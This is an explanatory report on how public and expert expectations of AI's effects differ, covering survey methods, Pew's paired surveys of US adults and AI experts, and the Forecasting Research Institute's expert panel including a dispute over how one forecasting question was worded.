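# Gaps between public and expert expectations of AI-driven change, and why they matter

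## What is being compared, and how expectations are measured

For more than a decade, survey researchers have asked people what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, the economy, safety and daily life. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 such questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Fewer studies have also asked experts the same questions. When they do, the answers often differ. The difference between public and expert predictions about AI is an *expectations gap*.

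The public expects some AI capabilities to arrive later than experts do, but is more likely to expect job losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert (the middle one when answers are ranked) gave even odds of 2030 or earlier, while the median member of the public said 2037. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that a majority of US adults expect AI to eliminate jobs within two decades, whereas experts are split. The public's two expectations are compatible, because 2037 falls within Pew's twenty-year window and AI could eliminate jobs without being highly capable.

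### How much, when, and whether it is good

Discussions of the gap between public and expert expectations tend to merge predictions about how large the change will be, when it will happen, and whether it will be desirable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all three in its 2026 survey. It measured size on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, experts on average expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, and the public 7.25. In the survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years.

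The survey also included *superforecasters*, people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments have been unusually accurate. They expected AI to reach the eight-hour milestone in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, but rated AI's eventual size slightly lower (7.89). A larger share of them (69.8%) thought its effects would be good.

A *timeline* is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many timelines concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most mental work, though each survey words it differently. The wording can matter more than the choice of respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two medians from a single 2023 survey of AI researchers, which were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and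 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year difference is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use, because an employer has to buy the machine, trust it and rearrange the work around it. If a clerk answers a question about automation with her office in mind and a scientist answers it with his laboratory in mind, they can give very different dates without disagreeing.

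Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate expectations about AI progress from expectations about its effects. They used *conditional forecasts*, predictions of what will happen if a stated scenario occurs. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, told respondents that the descriptions concerned capability and not adoption, and asked them to forecast economic growth under each. The economists' median forecast for mid-century growth was 2.5% a year overall, and 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true. From the first figure alone, a reader could not tell whether a forecaster who expects modest growth doubts that AI will progress rapidly or doubts that rapid progress would greatly affect the economy.

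Concern about AI is different from expectation. When Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% named job loss as a fear, more than named anything else. That figure measures how many people are worried, not how many jobs they expect to disappear. People can fear something very unlikely, such as a plane crash, and a worker close to retirement can think her occupation will probably vanish without worrying about it. In their review of opinion research, Dreksler and colleagues separate what people think about AI from what they feel about it and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into another. The sentiment index in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mostly measures feeling. It stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026, based on responses from over 7,300 US adults. By 2030, people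 will be able to check whether a forecast about eight-hour tasks was correct, but they won't be able to check a sentiment score that way.

### Who the experts are

"Expert" here means someone surveyed for their professional knowledge of AI, economics or AI policy. Some studies pool several professions, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) does so with a panel of 339. Pooling hides a lot, because each profession has its own interests and its own reasons for ending up in a sample.

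AI researchers know how the systems work, but they may not know how hospitals or insurers buy software. They may also expect more from AI than other people do, since few people enter a field they expect to fail. Survey results also depend on who replies. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) emailed 9,407 authors from leading machine-learning venues, and 582 (6.2%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as AI, which kept people with strong views on subjective experience in AI from selecting themselves. It could not control who had half an hour to spare, and 42% of the respondents who stated an academic rank were doctoral students.

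*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, compared with 39% of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff at AI companies may expect more because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. They also have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expect little of AI rarely apply for such jobs. The percentages alone don't show how much of the gap is due to inside knowledge and how much to self-selection.

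Economists have studied how slowly workplaces adopted earlier technologies, and those surveyed by Karger and colleagues cited adoption lags and historical base rates when they forecast growth close to its recent trend. Their training covers the economy better than it covers AI. Policy staff at think tanks follow the debates on regulation closely, but their jobs exist because someone thinks AI needs governing. The response rate was low here too. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, industry staff and policy staff; 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, more often male and more often European than those on the invitation list, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region, which had little effect on the main results. Only two of the 69 economists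 came from the pool of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates.

Superforecasters have the least obvious stake in AI, and their accuracy is documented. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It is unclear whether skill at predicting elections and border disputes carries over to predicting the state of technology in 2050.

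The direction of the gap can depend on which experts are compared with the public. Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, however, the public gave the rapid scenario a higher average probability (18.1%) than economists (14.0%) or superforecasters (12.6%) did.

### Who stands in for the public

Pollsters recruit members of the public in two main ways. For a *probability panel*, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as residential addresses. Every adult has a known chance of being invited, so pollsters can calculate a margin of error. Pew Research Center (2025) used its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, to survey US adults. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. Researchers then set quotas or apply weights so that the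 sample resembles the country on traits such as age and sex.

Quotas correct only the traits they cover. The 825 members of the public in the subjective-experience survey came from the opt-in platform Prolific and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. But more than half had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with little more than a third of American adults. People who take paid surveys online are probably also more comfortable with software than average, so their timelines may be closer to the experts' than the general public's are. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's sample of nearly 52,000 came through YouGov, a polling firm with an opt-in panel, and also needed weighting.

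### Two ways to ask for a date

A researcher who wants a timeline can fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely is this by 2100?"), or fix the probability and ask for a year ("in which year is it 50% likely?"). A forecaster with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way, but respondents often do not. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows this unusually clearly because researchers and the public both answered in both formats.

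The topic was whether an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it will perceive and feel things from its own point of view. In May 2024, about half of each group received questions with fixed years, and the rest received questions with fixed probabilities.

| Question | AI researchers: median (mean) | US public: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
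| Chance by 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| Year when 10% likely | 2030 (2059) | 2030 (2108) |
| Year when 50% likely | 2050 (2101) | 2050 (2179) |
| Year when 90% likely | 2100 (2254) | 2075 (2282) |

The question format changed the public's median answers and reversed how they compared with the researchers'. When the question fixed the year, the public gave a 60% chance by 2100, which was lower than the researchers' median. When it fixed the probability, the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, which was 25 years earlier than the researchers'.

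Much of the trouble probably arises because respondents who had to type a year could not answer "never". When asked separately for the chance that no AI system will *ever* have subjective experience, the public gave a median of 25% and the researchers 10%. Anyone who gives "never" a 25% chance cannot consistently go above 75% for any date, and at least half of the public gave it at least that. These people could not consistently name a year by which the chance would reach 90%, but most of those asked for one did. Dreksler and colleagues accept that the format may have pulled the forecasts earlier. They also discarded every answer of 9999 or later, which a sceptic might have typed to mean "never".

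The distortion looks worst for the most distant dates. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate the year of even odds, they found no significant difference between the two formats or between the two groups. That is some reason to trust a 50% date more than a 90% date, but the format still matters, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move expert timelines by ten to fifteen years under the same definition.

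The answer choices in a question can also mislead. Murphy and colleagues had their panel choose among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose. Another critic pointed out that panellists were predicting how the panel itself would later judge events, which is not quite the same as giving their own view. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, as commenters noted under its *Introducing LEAP*.

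### Medians, means and "don't know"

The same table can mislead in a second way. For the 50% year, both groups have a median of 2050, but the mean is 2101 for the researchers and 2179 for the public, a gap of 78 years. A few answers like 3000 or 5000 can raise a mean substantially, but they affect a median no more than any other answer above the middle. The median is therefore the safer summary of a timeline, but it hides how much people disagree. For 2034, the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 5% to 60%, and the middle half of the public's from 6.5% to 60%. When answers are this spread out, two groups can have medians a few points apart even though most of their answers overlap. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in economics, where differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each.

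Comparisons also depend on how analysts treat people who answer "don't know". Asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to compose music that evokes complex emotions, 48% of the public said no, 46% said yes and 6% did not know. If the last group is dropped, as analysts often do before calculating an average, the "no" share rises to 51%, turning a minority into a majority. The distortion is larger when more people are undecided. If 30 people in a hundred say yes, 20 say no and 50 do not know, dropping the undecided produces a 60% "yes" share. Where the public is less sure than the experts, dropping these answers means comparing the most opinionated part of the public with nearly all of the experts. Forecasting surveys avoid the problem by requiring a number from everybody, but some of those numbers mean very little.

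### Expectations and public decisions

A *status-quo expectation* is the belief that the coming years will look much like the present, for oneself or for society. People can expect society to change but not their own lives. Dreksler and colleagues report in their review of opinion research that people generally expect AI to raise unemployment, but most people in North America and Europe do not expect it to replace them in the next few years. Experts can hold status-quo expectations too, as the economists' forecasts of near-trend growth show.

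*Anticipatory policy* is law or public spending that a government adopts before the harm or change it addresses happens. Sarma and colleagues defend the general idea by comparison with defence planners, who prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

A public decision has *democratic legitimacy* when citizens have good reason to accept it as rightfully made, even if they disagree with it. Theorists dispute whether legitimacy comes from fair procedures, good results or both. The dispute matters in practice when a government wants to spend money or restrict a technology now because of a change that experts forecast but most voters do not expect.

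## Pew's paired surveys: the public expects harm where experts expect benefit

Americans and AI experts disagree widely about whether AI will do good. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, compares their views. Pew put the same questions to 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Moderators then interviewed 30 of the experts for about half an hour each.

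No register of AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers built one. They listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then removed people who lived outside the United States, leaving 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933, and about one in eight of those completed the survey. The first invitations drew so few replies that Pew paused, rewrote the invitations, and began offering a $25 gift card.

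Pew invited experts from several kinds of conference. NeurIPS and AAAI are academic meetings for technical research, while FAccT and AIES focus on fairness and ethics. The AI Summit New York and the AI and Big Data Expo are trade events, where many speakers presumably have something to sell. People who neither publish nor speak at such events could not be invited. That probably excluded much of the engineering staff at AI companies. It also excluded most labour economists, although several questions were about jobs. Too few experts who were Black, Hispanic, in government or at nonprofits replied for Pew to report each group's views separately.

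The public survey's response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it, though 91% of the panel members invited took part. Weighting corrects for some of this nonresponse. Pew had no population figures for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted. In *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, Pew senior researcher Brian Kennedy says these experts' views do not represent those of all AI experts.

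Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the experts' gender mix affects the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts surveyed were men. Men may well make up that share of the field, but if equal numbers of men and women had responded, the overall figure would have been about 50%. The public's figure was 17%, so the gender imbalance accounts for about a sixth of the gap.

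### Effects on the country, on work and on oneself

| Expectation for the next 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 56% | 17% |
| ... on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| ... on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| ... on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| ... on school education | 61% | 24% |
| ... on arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| ... on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
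| ... on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

Pew Research Center reports that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, 35% expected a negative effect, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and 16% were not sure. People who expected harm outnumbered people who expected benefit by two to one, but about half the public was in neither group. Far fewer experts expected an equal mix (23%) or were unsure (6%).

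The gap is wider when the question is about personal effects. Asked whether increased use of AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, 76% of experts and 24% of the public chose benefit. Only 15% of experts chose harm, compared with 43% of the public. A third of the public didn't know.

Experts were split on how AI would affect the total number of jobs, with 39% expecting fewer, 33% expecting little difference and 19% expecting more. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and only 5% expected more. Neither group had to say how many jobs would go, so "fewer jobs" covers both a slight dip and mass unemployment.

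### Which jobs

Pew also asked about particular occupations, and the two groups' answers were often close. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published several of the public's figures, and NBC Miami published several of the experts'.

| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years for | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% |
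| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% |

Truck driving is the big exception, probably because experts and the public disagree about what AI can already do. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought the AI of the day would drive people around better than professional drivers. Someone who doubts that a computer can drive has little reason to expect it to replace truckers. The public was more pessimistic than experts about teachers, doctors and musicians, though fewer than half of either group expected job losses in those occupations.

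The experts were about as likely as the public to expect job losses among cashiers, journalists and software engineers, and much more likely to expect them among truckers and lawyers. Yet they were far less likely to expect fewer jobs overall. The natural explanation is that many experts expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones and most of the public does not, though this is an inference because Pew didn't ask about replacement jobs directly. AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge whether a system can do a cashier's work. But labour economists are the ones to ask whether the economy will then create other work for cashiers, and the conference lists included few of them.

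### What the two groups share

Experts were as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections and news. Sixty-one percent of experts expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts, 66% of the public) and about biased decisions (55% each). The two groups differed again on job loss, with 56% of the public highly concerned compared with 25% of experts.

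In McClain and colleagues' main report, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (62% of the public and 53% of experts), and most had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly (59% and 55%).

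Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups held similar views of the government. They presumably have similar knowledge of AI, so the 21-point gap in confidence in companies must come from something else, such as loyalty, experience of corporate life, or the kind of person who takes each job.

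### The public since 2024

Pew repeated the jobs question in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of 3,488 US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. Most of the increase came from adults under 30 (61% to 73%) and those aged 30 to 49 (66% to 74%).

The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Adults over 65 were the most concerned age group in 2026 (59%) but the least likely to expect job losses (63%), so fear for jobs cannot fully explain the concern.

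*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. The negative share was 35% in 2024, but that survey asked about "the United States" rather than "society", so the rise suggests, but does not establish, that the public has become more pessimistic.

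The new Axios-CivicScience index measures expectations of economic growth and job creation separately, while Pew's question about the economy combines them. Berkowitz reports a net score for each of the index's six measures, which is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. In October 2026 faster economic growth scored +10, the only positive score of the six, and job creation scored −30.4. Pew found that only 21% of the public expected AI to be good for the economy. The polls differ in date and method, but the wording may explain much of the difference between this finding and the positive score for growth. A person can expect AI to make the economy grow and still think its effect on the economy is bad, if they take "the economy" to mean whether people like them can find work.

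Pew's 2026 surveys questioned only the public, so they don't update the gap itself. The public's 71% is not comparable with the experts' 39%, which dates from autumn 2024, because two years of rapid progress since then could have moved experts in either direction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't provide a newer comparison either. It covers 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, but they answered in June and July 2024, slightly before Pew's experts did, and the paper compares their answers with British polls from 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey did question both groups, but the positive share of its public sample (42.0%) is too far above Pew's 17% to treat that survey as a continuation of Pew's.

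### What wording changes

Differences that large raise the possibility that the public's pessimism is a product of question wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026 by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Roser included only surveys with random recruitment, excluding opt-in panels because they can produce absurd results.

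The ratio of negative to positive answers depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pew offers a middle answer ("equally concerned and excited"), which 37% of respondents chose in June 2026. Another 52% were negative and 9% positive, a ratio of nearly six to one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and the split was 55% to 34%, or about 1.6 to one. An editor could therefore report overwhelming hostility or a divided nation, depending on which poll they cited.

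In all five surveys, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Party does not explain this, since 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited.

Pew's question about how AI will affect people personally shows the same effect of a middle option. In 2024 respondents could choose benefit, harm or "not sure", and 43% chose harm. In February 2026 they could also say that the effect would be equally positive and negative. The negative share was then 31%, while the positive share was 23%, almost the same as the 24% two years earlier. Some people who had picked "harm" or "not sure" for lack of a better option probably chose the new one, which is a more likely explanation for the drop in the negative share than Americans becoming less afraid for themselves.

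### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, but the expectation of job losses extends beyond the United States. Pew's survey of 37 countries found that more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth, and it also found pessimism about AI's effect on economic inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The United States was the third most pessimistic country about jobs (TechSpot 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). The expectation of job losses is more common in high-income than in middle-income countries (Southern 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

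A Gallup poll published in the same month had more positive results, but the two polls asked about different things. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries covered. In 25 of them, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. A shop assistant in a middle-income country may enjoy a free translation tool and also expect shops to hire fewer assistants. The Gallup figure for daily life may also be higher because it leaves out people who had never heard of AI, who might have been warier.

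### Badly informed, or judging who will gain

One popular explanation for why the public is so much more negative than the experts is that people know too little about AI and would be more positive if they knew more. Another is that the public understands well enough that AI will create wealth but doubts that ordinary people will see much of it.

Part of the gap may exist because the public knows less about AI. The public was less sure than the experts on almost everything, and it rated AI's driving far lower. Only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over 20 years, compared with 74% of experts. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that experts think Americans interact with AI more often than Americans say they do, which suggests that many people don't notice the AI they already use (or that experts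 overrate its reach). Pew's staff allow for this lack of knowledge when they write questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, Pew's Eileen Yam described a retired aunt who hasn't used a computer at work for a decade and would be confused by a question that mentioned "data" or "patterns".

Public attitudes to AI have not become more positive as more people have used it, which counts against ignorance as the main cause of their pessimism. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and the expectation of job losses rose over the same period. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also the age group most likely to expect it to harm society (48%). Three in ten US adults, or roughly six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults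 said chatbots hurt it. Someone can use a chatbot daily without knowing how machine learning works, but these findings are at least a problem for the idea that people dislike AI because they haven't tried it.

International evidence on whether ignorance explains public concern about AI is hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025, reports that people with less education and people who go online less often were more likely to be concerned. Ignorance could explain the education pattern, but so could economic position. People with less education also tend to have less secure jobs and less bargaining power, so they have reason to expect a smaller share of any gains. The pattern between countries counts against ignorance, because worry about jobs is more common in rich countries, where people generally have better access to AI.

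The pattern of gaps is the first evidence for the second explanation. The gap on productivity (57 percentage points) is mostly about what AI can do, but the gaps are nearly as wide on personal benefit (52), how people do their jobs (50) and the economy (48), where people may be thinking of their own share of the gains. The gaps are small on elections (2) and news (8), where experts are voters and readers like everyone else and have no special reason to expect a gain. The Axios-CivicScience figures also fit this explanation well, since a public that expects more growth and fewer jobs expects the gains to go to someone else. Experts have grounds for optimism about their own share, and three quarters of them expected to benefit personally.

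Two findings count against the idea that people are mainly worried about their own losses. The first is that the gap was 40 points on medical care, even though patients would clearly benefit from better diagnosis. Perhaps people suspect that hospitals will use AI to save money, but doubt about the technology is the simpler explanation. Only 26% of the public thought AI would make better medical diagnoses than the professionals, and that was the highest share for any task. The second is that Americans in 2026 were gloomier about society (40% negative, 16% positive) than about themselves (31% and 23%), the reverse of what one would expect if they were mainly worried about their own losses. The findings are still consistent with a milder explanation, in which people worry about how the gains will be shared across society as well as about their own finances.

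My own summary of the evidence would be lopsided if it treated these as rivals for the whole gap.

 

Unfamiliarity probably accounts for a good part of the disagreement over what AI can do, as with truck driving. It explains much less of the disagreement over whether the results will be good. O'Donovan and colleagues reject the habit of blaming public mistrust on a poor grasp of science, and their comparison of researchers with the British public gives them some support. Both groups picked the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of the researchers.

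A large majority of the researchers also worried that AI would benefit some members of the public more than others and harm some more than others. Even so, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. People can therefore agree that the gains will be uneven and still disagree about whether the change is worth having. Those who expect to benefit, as most of Pew's experts do, can more easily conclude that it is.

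## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: the same forecasts from experts and the public

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The institute wanted answers that people could check, unlike the opinions Pew collected on whether AI would do good or harm. Most of the questions concern a measurable quantity on a stated date, and the institute writes down in advance how it will determine the answer. It plans to run the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions to see whether the same people change their minds.

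### How the panel works

The institute sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues invited computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, leading economists and economists who study AI, staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks that work on AI policy. By the end of the third survey, or *wave*, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had also taken part. Fewer people answer any single survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

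A typical question is what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Respondents see the latest known figure, 0.27% in late 2024, and then give three numbers that they think the true share has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. LEAP's headline results use the middle number, and the distance between the outer two shows how unsure the person is. Respondents also explain their reasoning in writing.

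The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public $8 a survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy, using a formula that pays people the most, on average, when they report exactly what they believe. The median time spent on each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters, and 29 for the public. Pew aims for its surveys to take 10 to 15 minutes.

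Most of the public sample had already worked hard for the institute. Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 participants from its earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a paid survey platform. Some of those projects had lasted weeks. Too few Republicans over 50 and too few people without education beyond high school replied, so the institute recruited more of both. It then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party.

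Weighting makes older Republicans with a high school diploma count for more, but the ones in the sample are still people who do long forecasting exercises for pay. As with other paid online samples, LEAP's public is probably closer to the experts than the real public is, so its figures may understate the gap. Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless answers explained the gap by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress. This suggests that carelessness does not explain the gap, but it cannot show how people who would never join such a panel would have answered.

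The experts who responded differed from those invited. 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff at the top AI companies were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the sample to better match the invitation list on these traits and several others, and the main results hardly changed.

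### What the first three waves found

| Median forecast, summer and autumn 2025 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of new US drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
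| Share of new US drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

The public also expected generative AI use at work to grow, but much less than the experts did. The public's forecast of 10% of US work hours was five times the 2% estimate that respondents saw. That was an older estimate, and generative AI assisted about 4.1% of work hours in November 2024.

Murphy and colleagues identified 68 forecasts, from 14 questions, in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more or less AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in 9%. The forecasts are not all independent, since one question could produce several. The question about AI-discovered drugs accounts for nine, because respondents gave three numbers for each of three years.

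The typical difference was also modest. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than a randomly chosen member of the public to give the faster forecast, over and above chance. This means that if you paired experts with members of the public at random and ignored ties, the expert would expect more progress in about 58 pairs out of 100. A quarter of the public thought self-driving cars would provide 29% or more of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert forecast 20%.

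The drug question is the most informative row in the table because the public expected a larger share than the experts did for 2027 but a smaller one for 2040. Between those years the public's forecast rises sixfold and the experts' about sixteenfold. The public seems to have started with a generous estimate of what AI already does and expected slower growth from there.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and they expected less progress in 26%. Their median forecast for self-driving cars in 2030 was 8%, lower than the public's. For drugs in 2040 it was 45%, the highest of any group.

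The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons among the four professions and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would have produced about 20. This is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm of Anthropic's staff, but only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of the five companies that Murphy and colleagues listed as leading, and samples this small can reveal only fairly large differences.

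Individual experts disagreed far more than professions did. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Most of the experts expected much less than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That May he said it could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, which is less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend but still growth. Murphy and colleagues concede that they cannot compare such statements directly with the panel's answers. Still,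 a report that quotes company leaders as experts will describe a much wider gap with the public than one that quotes LEAP.

### The dispute over the 23% figure

The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-quality novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert gave 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant and little more.

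Those percentages were not the experts' probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out, a person who answers that question is predicting a vote. (titotal writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, and credits another user with noticing the problem.)

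A simplified version of titotal's example shows how far a panellist's expected vote share for a scenario can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 10% would choose it even if it did not. She should then expect an average vote share of 26% (20% of 90 plus 80% of 10). Another panellist who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects a quarter of his colleagues to choose it anyway, should answer 25%. Their answers are nearly the same even though they hold very different beliefs about AI.

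The best answer also depends on the scoring formula. If the institute penalises the square of the error, the first panellist should answer 26%, the average of what she expects. If it penalises the absolute size of the error, she should answer 10%, the most likely result. The institute used squared errors, but probably few respondents worked this out during the survey. The descriptions of the three scenarios filled three and a half pages, and the survey did not repeat the question after them. One superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. The institute's staff also described it incorrectly in two different ways, once in the main text of their paper and once in a footnote.

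The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the paper and its launch announcement. Its staff now write that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. They defended the question's design, however, because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, the paper's corresponding author, added that asking people to predict their peers' verdict helps separate a stubborn panellist's private opinion from the group's. He also said the error had no large effect on the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings.

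titotal accepts that last point, and so should anyone who looks at the rest of the data, because forecasts of work hours or electricity use do not depend on how panellists vote. But one question cannot tell the institute both what a person believes and what she thinks her colleagues will say. titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability directly and then add a second question that the institute can score. That would have cost the respondents perhaps another minute.

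The dispute matters for the expectations gap because this was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect more progress than experts did. The public gave the rapid scenario 26% on average, and the experts gave it 23%. On the corrected reading, members of the public were predicting how a panel of experts would vote, and few of them can have had much idea how it would. Someone with no idea might give each scenario a third, and enough answers like that would raise the public's average. In the institute's later economic study, which also used three speeds of progress, the public again gave the rapid scenario more weight than economists did. The pattern is therefore probably real, but even splits could explain it in both studies.

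### Wave 8: experts move and the public barely does

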